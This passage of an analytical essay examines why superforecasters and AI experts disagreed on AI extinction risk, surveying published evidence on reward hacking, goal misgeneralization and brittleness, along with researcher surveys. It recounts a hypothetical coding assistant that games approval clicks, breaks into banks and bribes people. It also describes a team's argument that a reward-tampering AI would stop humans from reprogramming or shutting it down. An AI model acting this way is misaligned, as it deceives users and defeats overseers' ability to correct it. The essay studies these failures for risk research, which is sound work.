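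Its main example shows the difference between brittleness and goal misgeneralization in a single agent. The agent had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order, often by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing useful, which is a brittle failure. Goal misgeneralization appeared when they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent moved as skillfully as ever but followed the partner from one penalty to the next. Although it could observe the penalties, it did far worse than an agent moving at random.

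Shah and colleagues also found a case in a language model. They showed Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten example conversations in which the model had to ask for two unknown values before working out a sum. They then gave it sums with no unknowns, and when asked to work out 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" They admit that their other language-model case is doubtful. InstructGPT gave a user detailed advice on shoplifting, although OpenAI had trained it to be harmless. It may have learned to be informative even when that was harmful, but the people rating its answers had been told to put helpfulness first, so the training may have rewarded advice like this.

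Shah and colleagues' paper on goal misgeneralization explains in more detail than any other experimental paper in the record how such a failure could end in catastrophe. They imagine a powerful programming assistant that has learned to get people to click "accept" on its code rather than to write good code. Once it is capable enough, it breaks into banks and bribes people to keep clicking. They consider the story quite implausible as written, but know of no technical reason that rules out something like it. They also concede that many of their examples tell us little about how likely goal misgeneralization is, because they designed those examples to produce it.

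### Brittleness

Brittleness had a longer and more precise record. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel a picture. They searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label, and found one that was very hard to see for every network and picture they studied. In one set of examples, the network labeled every altered picture an ostrich.

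These tiny, carefully chosen changes reduced accuracy far more than random noise did. Networks got 0% of the altered handwritten digits right, while a network still got 51% right on digits with so much random noise that a person could hardly read them. Between 2% and 87% of the altered digits, depending on the pair of networks, also fooled a network other than the one they were made to fool.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave reasons to think that AI can also fail in ordinary use, with no attacker searching for such changes. The team, mostly from Google, trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, changing only the random numbers that set each copy's starting point. On the usual test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with hardly any variation. On heavily pixelated versions of the same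 pictures, the average fell to 19.7%, and the differences between copies were about 20 times as large. A copy's score on the usual test did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated pictures.

Medical systems showed the same pattern. Ten copies of a system for detecting eye disease differed more from one another on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. D'Amour and colleagues also cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots.

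D'Amour and colleagues found that two systems can pass the same test equally well despite having learned different things. This is more worrying than a classifier's failure on blurry pictures, which on its own is little evidence about extinction, because designers can miss goal misgeneralization for the same reason. Larger models did perform better. One that had first trained on a much bigger collection of images scored 86.2% on the usual test and 55.5% on the pixelated pictures. This gave some support to the view that progress will fix brittleness, although D'Amour and colleagues found that copies of the larger model still differed from one another in the same unpredictable way.

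### Failures in public use

Some failures had made headlines. In March 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and users soon got it to post racist and abusive messages, partly by telling it to repeat what they wrote. Microsoft took it offline within a day. Tay doesn't clearly fit any of the three kinds of failure, but brittleness comes closest, since the system failed when users set out to provoke it.

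The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, gathers news reports of harm or near-harm involving AI, such as self-driving car crashes and wrongful arrests after mistaken face matches. By late 2022 it held a few hundred incidents. Readers need no technical knowledge to use it, and it was the easiest part of the record to browse. It was less useful for judging extinction risk, because most of the incidents involve errors, bias or careless use, and few involve a capable system pursuing the wrong aim. One that does is Incident 65, the CoastRunners boat, which the database labels "post-deployment" although the boat raced only in an experiment.

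Examples of reward hacking in real products were harder to find. Pan and colleagues cite YouTube, where recommendations designed to increase viewing time left users less satisfied. Readers could easily take this for an ordinary business decision, since longer viewing also brings in advertising money.

### What the record lacked

In order of date, the main items were these:

| First public | Work | Where the failures occurred | Could an untrained reader follow it? |
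|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | Szegedy and colleagues | Image recognition | The pictures, but not the method |
| June 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Mostly thought experiments | Mostly |
| December 2016 | OpenAI | A video game | Yes |
| March 2018 | Lehman and colleagues | Simulated evolution | Yes |
| April 2020 | Krakovna and colleagues | Mostly games and simulations | Yes |
| November 2020 | D'Amour and colleagues | Image recognition, medicine, language | The introduction, with effort |
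| November 2020 | AI Incident Database | Products in use | Yes |
| May 2021 | Langosco and colleagues | Video games | The coin experiment, but not the formal definition |
| January 2022 | Pan and colleagues | Simulations and a video game | The highway example |
| October 2022 | Shah and colleagues | Simulations and language models | Mostly |
| October 2022 | Gao and colleagues | Language models | Barely |

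The most obvious gap in the published record is the lack of failure rates. Krakovna's list had about 60 cases, but nobody knew how many training runs they came from. The incident database has the same problem, since it depends on what journalists choose to report and does not count the systems that worked. When researchers did publish percentages for reward hacking or goal misgeneralization, they had usually designed the experiment to produce the failure.

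Another limitation is that most of the reward hacking took place in games and simulations, where mistakes do little harm and an agent can try millions of times. Krakovna and colleagues answer that the underlying problem is a designer's false assumption, and that designers make those in the real world too. A traffic system's designers might assume, for instance, that its software has no security holes. This is a good argument, but in 2022 a skeptic could still point out that it had little real-world evidence behind it.

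During the tournament, few people outside the field had used a capable chatbot long enough to see it fail. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a month after the tournament closed. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and threatened some users, followed in February 2023.

Some of the experts' knowledge of AI failures was much better documented than the rest. Their knowledge of brittleness was almost completely documented. Superforecasters who did not know that tiny changes to an image could make a classifier fail had missed nine years of published work, including quantitative results.

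Plain-language accounts of reward hacking, in which AI systems cheat, had been in print since at least 2016. A January 2022 paper reported that more capable agents sometimes cheat more, and a determined outsider could have understood its main result. Careful measurements for language models appeared in the last two weeks of the tournament, too late for most forecasters to use. This published record did not show how often reward hacking turned up in everyday research or how long the usual fixes lasted. If the experts knew those things, they had learned them from their own work or from colleagues.

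Before October 2022, the experimental evidence for goal misgeneralization came mainly from one paper about agents in simple games. This is the kind of failure that best supports a fear of extinction, but an AI researcher who worried about it in the summer of 2022 was relying mostly on theoretical arguments and a few video-game experiments, all of which a superforecaster could have read too.

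## What did the forecasters read and write about AI failures?

It is hard to tell whether any superforecasters read the plain-language accounts of reward hacking, though they could have read several in an evening, and OpenAI's post on the boat race takes only about ten minutes. The evidence consists of a few descriptions of the background material that FRI handed out, a published digest of the teams' arguments, and what some participants wrote afterward. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) describes the most pressing practical question for future work as why the experts' much higher estimates did so little to move the superforecasters.

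### The background material

FRI gave participants some background on AI risk along with its questions. A commenter under Hadshar's post, citing the tournament's full report, lists seven earlier estimates that FRI included: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. A participant remembers that the question documentation mentioned Toby Ord's 10% and a similar figure from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written a long report on AI risk for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Neither mentions an account of a real AI system misbehaving, though neither was trying to describe everything FRI supplied.

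A forecaster can learn from a list like this how worried other people are, but not what worries them. The commenter suspects that the list anchored the experts, who were afraid to stray far from 5%, while the superforecasters noticed that most of the numbers came from effective altruism, a charitable movement that has long worried about AI. The participant who remembers Ord and Carlsmith, and who had put the chance of extinction at 22%, suspects instead that the list held estimates down because others treated 10% as the most alarmed view a sane person could hold. Both explanations are guesses. The two groups had the same numbers, so the list could explain the gap only if it affected them differently.

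Carlsmith did give an argument for his figure. He broke the risk into steps, estimated the probability of each one assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the results. Hadshar reports the first four estimates. Carlsmith thought it 65% likely that by 2070 people could afford to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands how power works, and 80% likely that they would have strong reasons to do so. He gave a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to make than versions that look good enough to use but would seek power in ways nobody intended, and a 65% chance that some of these power-seeking systems would cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.

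$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \approx 0.14$$

Experience of AI failures bears mainly on the 40%. Suppose a forecaster accepted Carlsmith's other numbers but changed this one to 5% because they had never come across a system that pursued the wrong goal. The product would fall from about 14% to 1.7%. This eightfold drop is as large as the gap between the experts and the superforecasters on extinction. One participant recalls, without having checked their notes, that about an eighth of their group copied Carlsmith's method with their own numbers. Those people must have considered how hard it would be to build safe AI, but they may have answered from intuition.

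### What the teams wrote

Each team wrote a rationale summing up its discussion, and Hadshar's digest quotes nine of them on AI catastrophe and extinction. On misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, the forecasters mostly wrote about people and institutions. The more worried forecasters argued that companies chase profit, that the threat sounds too strange to attract enough investment, and that developers may get few chances to correct a mistake. Others replied that safety research was growing and that developers would build in fail-safes or use some AI systems to check others. The digest includes no observed cases of reward hacking or goal misgeneralization, such as the boat or the upside-down Lego block.

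The teams cited real systems when they argued about progress. Team 343 pointed out that GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could do simple math that nobody had programmed into it. A member of Team 344 named four recent systems (PaLM, Minerva, AlphaCode and Imagen) and thought most researchers ten years earlier would have considered such abilities very unlikely by 2022. So some participants were following AI news closely, but the examples they cited were mostly successes.

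The forecasters made up their examples of the dangers. Team 338 imagined an AI that stops metal from corroding by reducing the oxygen in the atmosphere, and Team 343 imagined one that cools the planet because computers run better in the cold. The corrosion story is a case of reward hacking, so Team 338 had come across the idea. But an invented example is not evidence that such things happen, and a skeptic can dismiss it as science fiction. The Lego block example is harder to dismiss, although it is much less frightening.

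Some members of Team 337 argued that AIs were unlikely to have ill intent and asked what incentive they would have to act against people. Real cases would have been a good answer. For example, OpenAI's agent crashed into other boats to collect points, without any ill intent toward them. A forecaster who knew of that case might still have doubted that AI would kill everyone, but would have needed a different reason.

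Team 344 came closest to citing a measurement. It cited a contest run by the forecasting company Hypermind, in which forecasters had underestimated AI progress on most benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one related to safety. The quoted passage does not name that benchmark, but it was probably a test of how well image classifiers withstand tiny, deliberate changes to pictures, a weakness that researchers had reported in 2013. Team 344 called the result an isolated data point, and it concerns brittleness, the kind of failure least informative about extinction risk. Still, it is more useful than another anecdote because it suggests that researchers were slow to fix a problem they had known about for nine years.

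### How Team 341 used what it knew

Team 341 used one kind of AI failure to argue for lower risk and another to argue for higher risk.

Its members knew about data poisoning, in which an attacker slips doctored examples into the data a system learns from. They noted that researchers had already demonstrated it on image classification, speech recognition, language processing and reinforcement learning. They expected governments, protesters and criminals to attack advanced AI this way, and concluded that the attacks would slow its development and might at times reverse it. They therefore took a documented weakness as a reason to expect less danger from AI. In terms of Bayes' rule, they treated the evidence as more likely in a world where AI never kills everyone, so the fraction in the formula would be below one. This is a reasonable inference, although a system that attackers can corrupt is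 also dangerous in other ways.

The same team recorded an argument that a system trained to maximize its reward can get it either by doing its job or by tampering with whatever delivers the reward. The team thought tampering would usually be easier. "The team's AI expert" then argued that people who noticed the tampering would want to reprogram the system or shut it down. The system would predict this and could protect its reward only by stopping them, which would probably be catastrophic for humanity.

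This argument was not tacit knowledge, since an expert put it into words and the team recorded it clearly enough for a stranger to follow. It may have come from a published paper. The team's phrase about an AI "intervening in the provision of its reward" is nearly the title of one that Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne published in August 2022. So forecasters in at least one team did hear the basic theory behind the fear of reward hacking from an expert.

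The quoted passage cites no observed cases, although some existed for one part of the argument. The evolved program that deleted the files of right answers, for example, had tampered with its own test. Other published evidence weakened the argument, which assumes that a system trained on reward will come to care about the reward itself. The CoinRun agent had learned to go right rather than to seek its reward. A superforecaster who had read the goal misgeneralization papers could have raised this objection, and the expert could have replied that an agent with the wrong goal is not reassuring either. The digest contains no sign of such an exchange. The team's phrase also suggests that it had only one AI expert, so what it learned about AI failures may have depended heavily on what that person thought to mention.

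### What the digest cannot show

The forecasters may have known about real cases even though none appear in Hadshar's digest. Participants exchanged millions of words, the teams summarized these in rationales, and the digest quotes only a selection from the rationales. Someone could have linked to Krakovna's list in a comment thread without the link appearing in the digest. People also tend not to write down what everyone in a discussion already accepts.

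But the digest still mentions GPT-3 and PaLM. If the teams had discussed AI failures as often as AI achievements, it would probably mention a real case of reward hacking too, so such cases likely played little part in the argument. The digest doesn't show whether most forecasters had never heard of them or had read about them and thought them unimportant. FRI could learn more by searching the original comments for phrases such as "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" and reading the replies.

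### Time to read, and a reason to

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts to estimate biological risks, says that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, which had 59 questions. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, writes in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023) that FRI asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 questions assigned to them and encouraged them to look at more. Someone who spent 40 hours on 15 questions would have had an average of two hours and 40 minutes for each, including time to write up a forecast and answer teammates. That is enough time to read one or two plain-language accounts of AI failures, but not to discover a scattered technical literature without help, especially one whose vocabulary was still changing.

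The discussion was little help. McCluskey found the website so complicated that he had to go through many pages to keep up with new comments. He thought the conversation was moderately productive at first but had sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks, with more than two months left. He found almost nothing new in the wikis, where teams set out their arguments for one another. Another participant, Damien Laird, doubts that people could discuss such complex topics adequately in written threads with long gaps between replies, and he kept wanting to set up calls to examine people's assumptions.

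Some participants hardly tried. One wrote in a blog comment, quoted by a reader under Hadshar's post, that only about a third of their group joined the discussion. FRI apparently counted this person as a superforecaster, though they think it should not have. Another participant saw people give an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. A third participant partly disagrees and thinks the best discussions came in the later stages. People with a complaint may be more likely to post a comment, so these stories probably make the tournament sound worse than it was. A few careless answers would also barely change a median of 88 forecasts. Low effort matters more because participants might not have read an expert's evidence.

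Those who did have time may have seen no reason to study AI failures if they expected AI progress to stall. McCluskey writes that many superforecasters took recent progress in AI for the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and that he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. They can't all have expected progress to stall, since the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060. They also didn't dismiss the danger. When FRI asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

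McCluskey's main success came from suggesting something to read. One participant thought it a great mystery how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical treatment of causation, and the participant came to see that the problem might be solvable. We would expect this if useful knowledge was published but unread. However, the reading was about what AI might be able to do, not how it fails, and McCluskey thought the man probably had other doubts that he never got around to describing. An expert who replied to McCluskey's account also says they persuaded quite a few people to raise their estimates of risk, partly by making points those people had not considered, but that this made little difference overall.

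Discussion could also make the experts' forecasts worse. McCluskey reports that the AI experts' forecast of how much developers would spend on computing for the largest AI experiment by 2030 fell from $10 billion to $180 million after the persuasion stages. By July 2023, when he wrote, he had seen an estimate of up to $150 million for a single model planned by the AI company Anthropic, so the experts' original forecast was almost certainly closer to the truth. McCluskey guesses that the superforecasters were more persuasive because they had more practice at turning general knowledge into probabilities. They also outnumbered the AI experts by about three to one on the extinction question, which he thinks put mild pressure on the experts to conform.

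Someone can argue well about probabilities and still be wrong about AI. But the superforecasters' judgment held up well over the tournament as a whole. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. A superforecaster who gave little weight to an AI expert's hunch could not have known that the experts' forecasts would prove better on AI.

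### Knowledge that McCluskey could not put into words

McCluskey is the clearest example of something like tacit knowledge in the tournament. He thought AI was underhyped in 2022 but was unprepared to explain why. His impression was that the most general AI systems had gone from matching less than 1% of human thinking a decade earlier to about 10%, but he never managed to support this with solid evidence. By 2023 he could point to OpenAI's efforts to stop its models from doing things such as giving out recipes for napalm, but in 2022 he had much less that he could put into words.

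But McCluskey was a superforecaster, and his impression was about AI's capabilities, not its failures. If tacit knowledge separated the groups, it did not separate them completely. His impression may also have been wrong in its details, since there is no agreed way to measure a percentage of human thinking.

He suspects that the scoring discouraged people from relying on this kind of evidence. For dates after 2030, participants earned points for matching what others believed, and people cannot expect others to share a hunch they cannot explain. In Hadshar's slightly different account, participants gave their own forecast, separately predicted other people's, and were scored on the prediction. Under that rule, an expert could report an unusual estimate without losing points, but would gain none by finding evidence that other forecasters were unlikely to see.

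The people who scored best under this rule were less worried than their peers. Among the top fifth of scorers, the median estimate of extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, compared with 0.38% and 3% for the full groups. This is weak evidence that the people who understood the other side best had heard the case for concern and rejected it. The top fifth included only five experts, and superforecasters outscored experts by being better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they already knew. Experts who shared the superforecasters' low estimates would also have found those estimates easier to guess.

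### Arguments that a list of failures would not answer

Many forecasters thought extinction unlikely for reasons unrelated to how AI systems behave. Team 339 said that perhaps the most common argument against extinction was the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people. Team 344 pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand belong to tribes with no need of the outside world. These forecasters argued that even an AI with terrible goals would have little reason to hunt down every one of them. A superforecaster convinced by this could have read every paper on reward hacking without changing their estimate of extinction risk.

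This argument explains less of the gap than its popularity suggests. The experts put AI catastrophe at 12% and extinction at 3%, so they seem to have thought that about one AI catastrophe in four would cause extinction. The superforecasters' figures of 2.13% and 0.38% imply a little more than one in six. Dividing one median by another is only a rough guide to what individuals believed. If the superforecasters had adopted the experts' one in four, their extinction estimate would have risen only from 0.38% to about 0.53%. Most of the disagreement was about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all, and evidence that AI systems pursue the wrong goals is directly relevant to that question.

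Some superforecasters who knew the field well still thought the danger from AI was remote. One, who reports having a doctorate in machine learning, argued after the results came out that simply adding a penalty to a system's objective can limit the risk. An AI smart enough to get around the penalty, they wrote, would also have to be malevolent. Charles Ofria's digital organisms got around his safeguard twice, though they had neither intelligence nor malice. Someone with a doctorate in the field had probably come across reward hacking, if not Ofria's example. To persuade this forecaster, an expert would have had to show why a trick that evolved in a tiny program is evidence about a machine that could kill billions of people.

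## Did the experts have hands-on knowledge, and does it go with higher estimates?

A superforecaster with a doctorate in machine learning does not fit the idea that the experts were worried because they, unlike the superforecasters, had worked with AI systems. Some of the experts may not fit it either. In describing its 32 AI experts, FRI does not say how many had ever trained a model.

### Who counted as an AI expert

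Besides the AI experts, the panel had 12 specialists in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks, nine in climate, and 15 "general" experts who studied long-run threats to humanity. Two analysts sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements. According to FRI's full report, the panel included well-published AI researchers from top university and company labs, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general.

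At least a few of the AI experts had probably trained systems themselves. But people can also build a publication record on AI by writing about regulation or ethics, and FRI's categories do not separate them from people who train agents for a living.

Some participants doubted how much the experts knew. McCluskey did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant, skeptical of the danger, thought most people on the worried side had only a surface-level grasp of the field. Neither could judge the whole panel, since they would have missed an experienced researcher who rarely posted. The screening may also have let in some unqualified people. One person who heard about the tournament from a blog says FRI accepted them even though they had no relevant qualifications. They gave up early and do not know whether FRI used their forecasts.

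In 2023 FRI ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 skeptics worked together to find out why they disagreed. The report on it, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes a similar doubt from the blogger Scott Alexander. He wondered whether some of the tournament's AI experts were just "people who make robot arms or something" and had never come across the arguments about extinction.

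If hands-on experience is what matters, though, someone who makes robot arms is the right person to ask. Two of the best published examples of reward hacking by 2022, the upside-down Lego block and the hand that hovered in front of the camera, came from training simulated robots to handle objects. A robotics specialist might have seen more cheating than anyone else in the tournament without having thought about extinction. FRI could have counted that person as an AI expert, along with a think-tank researcher who knew every argument about extinction but had never watched a system cheat. The median of 3% does not show what either kind of person believed.

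The biologists and nuclear specialists presumably knew little more about AI failures than the superforecasters did. If they were nearly as worried about AI as the AI experts were, knowledge of AI failures could hardly explain the AI experts' worry. But experts from all the fields shared teams from the second stage onward. One participant who joined as a biology expert says they just went with everyone else's predictions on the AI questions because they had little to contribute. The non-AI experts' final forecasts therefore partly reflect their teammates' views, and their private forecasts from the first stage would be better evidence.

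### Did the experts arrive worried?

The experts and superforecasters differed in other ways besides their knowledge of AI. About 42% of the experts told FRI they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. Many of the experts may have been worried before they learned much about how AI systems behave, or may have chosen their work because they were worried.

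FRI's percentages cover all 80 experts, so the share of AI experts who had been to an effective altruism meetup could be higher or lower than 42%. Hadshar reports extinction forecasts from 29 AI experts. If 42% of them had been to a meetup, about 12 had and 17 had not. If, as an extreme case, all 12 gave higher estimates than any of the 17, the median of the 17 would be the ninth-lowest of the 29 forecasts. If that forecast was 0.5%, the experts who had not been to a meetup barely differed from the superforecasters, but if it was 2%, most of the gap would remain even without the meetup-goers.

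Even the first result would not rule out the knowledge explanation, because people in and around effective altruism also shared accounts of AI failures. DeepMind's post on specification gaming, for example, also appeared on LessWrong, a forum that many effective altruists read. An expert might have first heard about the boat that went in circles from someone at a meetup. Attending meetups could have made people more worried by giving them evidence, by surrounding them with worried friends, or both.

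Selection could also have made the gap look smaller than it is. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters turned FRI down because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks and because they did not expect to enjoy the questions. If these people had taken part, the experts' median would probably have been higher and the superforecasters' lower.

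Readers of the results have suggested effects in the other direction. Forecasters who became convinced that AI might kill everyone could have left forecasting to work on the problem, so those who remained would be less worried. Joining a four-month forecasting contest is also an odder choice for a working scientist than for a hobby forecaster, so the experts who joined and stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity. These are all guesses, and nobody has measured the size of the effects.

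The 2023 study cannot show whether hands-on knowledge goes with higher estimates, because FRI chose its participants for their opinions. Rosenberg and colleagues found the concerned group through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and through the wider effective altruism community. All 11 concerned participants were domain experts, but so were two of the 11 skeptics.

### How worried are published researchers?

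The research group AI Impacts has run several surveys of people who publish at leading machine-learning conferences. These samples are larger and less selective than FRI's expert panel, so they can show whether FRI's experts were more worried than AI researchers in general. Most of the people surveyed have presumably trained models, which also makes them a better group than FRI's panel for testing whether hands-on experience goes with higher estimates.

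The 2022 survey took place in the same summer as the tournament, and 738 people replied, about 17% of those invited. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad (for example, human extinction). In a second survey in late 2023, 2,778 people replied, about 15% of those invited, and the median was again 5%.

FRI's AI experts, who gave 3%, therefore do not seem more alarmed than their profession. AI Impacts set no deadline and asked about "extremely bad" outcomes, which include more than extinction, and both differences should raise its answers. The people who replied to its surveys may also have been more interested in the risks than those who ignored the invitation. Still, the surveys make it harder to argue that FRI got 3% only because it recruited so many effective altruists. Karger also found it reassuring that his experts' estimates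 were close to those in earlier studies.

But the surveys also weaken the hands-on explanation. Very few people in FRI's public survey can have trained an AI system, yet the public's median estimate was 2%, close to the AI experts', and it was the superforecasters who differed. People clearly don't need experience with AI to give an estimate like 2% or 3%.

Busy researchers who answer "a few percent" on a questionnaire may only mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". The public may use such numbers the same way, since its 2% estimate fell almost to zero once people had seen the odds of other rare events.

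Answers to two questions in the 2022 AI Impacts survey are evidence for this. One group of researchers gave a median probability of 5% that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Another group gave a median of 10% that this happens *because humans cannot control AI*, which cannot be more likely because it is only one way for the first outcome to happen. If a change of wording can double the median when it should not raise it at all, the difference between 3% and 5% means very little.

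The spread of answers is more informative than the median. In 2022, 48% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and 25% gave zero. If the zeros are taken literally, a quarter of the people who published at these conferences were less worried than the median superforecaster. In 2023, the share giving at least 10% was between 38% and 51%, depending on the question.

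Training AI systems does not seem to be enough to convince someone of the danger, because the people who do it disagree, even the most experienced. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could endanger civilization, but Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that LeCun thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe is effectively zero. All three have spent decades building such systems, so a lack of practice cannot explain LeCun's confidence.

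This does not fully refute the hands-on explanation, because machine learning is a broad field. Someone who improves image classifiers sees brittleness all the time but may never have watched an agent exploit its reward. If seeing reward hacking made people much more worried and seeing brittleness made them less worried, a survey that mixed the two kinds of researcher would show this sort of disagreement. Testing that would require knowing what each respondent had worked on.

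### Theory and practice in Field's survey

Field studied what separates worried AI experts from relaxed ones. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 took part. Participants had to have published research or worked in a machine-learning job for at least a year. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom Field reached through a safety fellowship in Cambridge.

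He asked how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from the literature on AI safety. One of the safety ideas was *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. It is central to the theoretical case for AI risk because it suggests that even an AI with a harmless-sounding goal might resist being shut down. Only 21% of respondents knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The abstract wrongly says that 21% "had heard of" it.) The "AI alignment problem" was much more familiar, but a third of them had still never heard of it or knew little more than the name.

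The people who knew these ideas least were also the least concerned. Another of the four was *scalable oversight*, ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents who knew it, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AIs off if they behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field also broke the answers down by job. On his scale, 1 means strong disagreement and 5 means strong agreement:

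| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

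The safety researchers differ on almost every line from the academics and industry workers, who are close to each other. But the groups are small, so the slight differences between industry and academia could easily be chance. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions, and the industry averages fit a group of 14.

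Those seven people could also account for much of the link between knowledge and concern, though probably not all of it. Their answers on switching AIs off averaged 1.29, which is too low for any of them to have agreed with the statement. About 25 respondents knew the term "scalable oversight", and 15% of them, or roughly four people, agreed. If all seven safety researchers knew the term, then about four of the other 18 agreed, or a little over 20%. That is still only about half the 41% among people who did not know it.

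This result suggests that concern is linked more to familiarity with a literature than to hands-on work. All of Field's respondents had some background in machine learning and some familiarity with its algorithms. If that background were enough to raise concern, knowing the theory should have made little difference. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others and were less likely to be engineers. Academics had the most professional experience, with a median of about five years, but were far less worried than the safety researchers.

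Field relates this to a distinction drawn by Jacob Steinhardt, one of the researchers who found that more capable agents sometimes hack their rewards more. People who take an "engineering" approach to AI safety start from problems in existing systems and ask which will get worse, while those who take a "philosophy" approach reason about very advanced systems, often with thought experiments. If the knowledge explanation is right, AI experts became worried through the engineering approach. Field thinks his most concerned respondents were worried about future superintelligent systems rather than existing failures, which sounds more like the philosophy approach. This is an interpretation, because he did not ask them how they came to their views.

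The table is also consistent with the idea that people who often see AI systems fail may become less worried. Only 27% of all respondents thought existing methods could produce AGI, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Safety researchers were more likely to think so than academics or industry workers. One respondent wrote that the language models of the time had no motives of their own and couldn't reason well enough to produce new knowledge.

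### Why the link may not be causal

Field suggests that skepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. His data cannot show this, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it. For example, someone who thought the danger was imaginary would be unlikely to apply for the Cambridge fellowship.

The link is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity is associated with only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Of those who knew the theory, 29% still expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others.

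People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. Most respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control. A vocabulary test may therefore understate how well researchers know the arguments.

One part of the survey could have shown whether reading about AI risk causes concern, because Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short passages. Participants rated the same statements before and after reading. Three passages warned about dangerous technology: one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a news article about preventing misuse of AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after reading, but not by enough to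 rule out chance, and the warnings did not clearly raise it more than the news article did.

If a few pages of argument could make a skeptic worried, this experiment should have given some sign of it. But only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each passage, and the reading took less than five minutes. The passages also offered arguments and scenarios instead of a list of observed failures. One respondent complained that "there is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Someone with that objection might take more notice of an observed failure, such as a robot arm that fooled the people grading it.

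Field did not ask about hands-on experience with AI failures. His questions about familiarity did not include reward hacking or goal misgeneralization, and someone can know what a Markov random field is (one of his four machine-learning ideas) without having seen a system exploit its reward. A more direct survey would ask researchers how often they have seen this happen, how long their fixes lasted, and whether they expected the problem before it appeared. It would also ask how likely they think AI is to cause a catastrophe, and compare the answers of people who had read the same papers but trained different kinds of systems.

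## What does hands-on work teach that papers leave out, and how much weight can it bear?

Researchers have written down some of what they learn from training AI systems, though often in blog posts rather than papers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) described what he had learned working on robotics at Google Brain. Much of his post is now out of date, because companies now routinely use reinforcement learning to train language models. But it is good evidence of what a researcher could have known before the tournament that the results sections of papers left out.

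### What researchers told each other

When Irpan joined Google Brain, he set out to reproduce a published algorithm and expected to need two or three weeks. He had some experience and could ask questions of the paper's first author, who was an intern there, but it took him six weeks. Bugs were hard to find because even correct code often failed. On one of the simplest tasks, balancing a pendulum, he ran his finished program ten times and changed only the random numbers it started from. Three of the ten runs failed, and he writes that "a 30% failure rate counts as working."

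If an image classifier did no better than chance in three runs out of ten, Irpan would be almost sure there was a bug. When a reinforcement learning run fails, though, he can't tell whether he made a mistake, chose bad settings or was unlucky. He quotes an online comment in which Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, said he had needed about six weeks to get his own program to work half the time.

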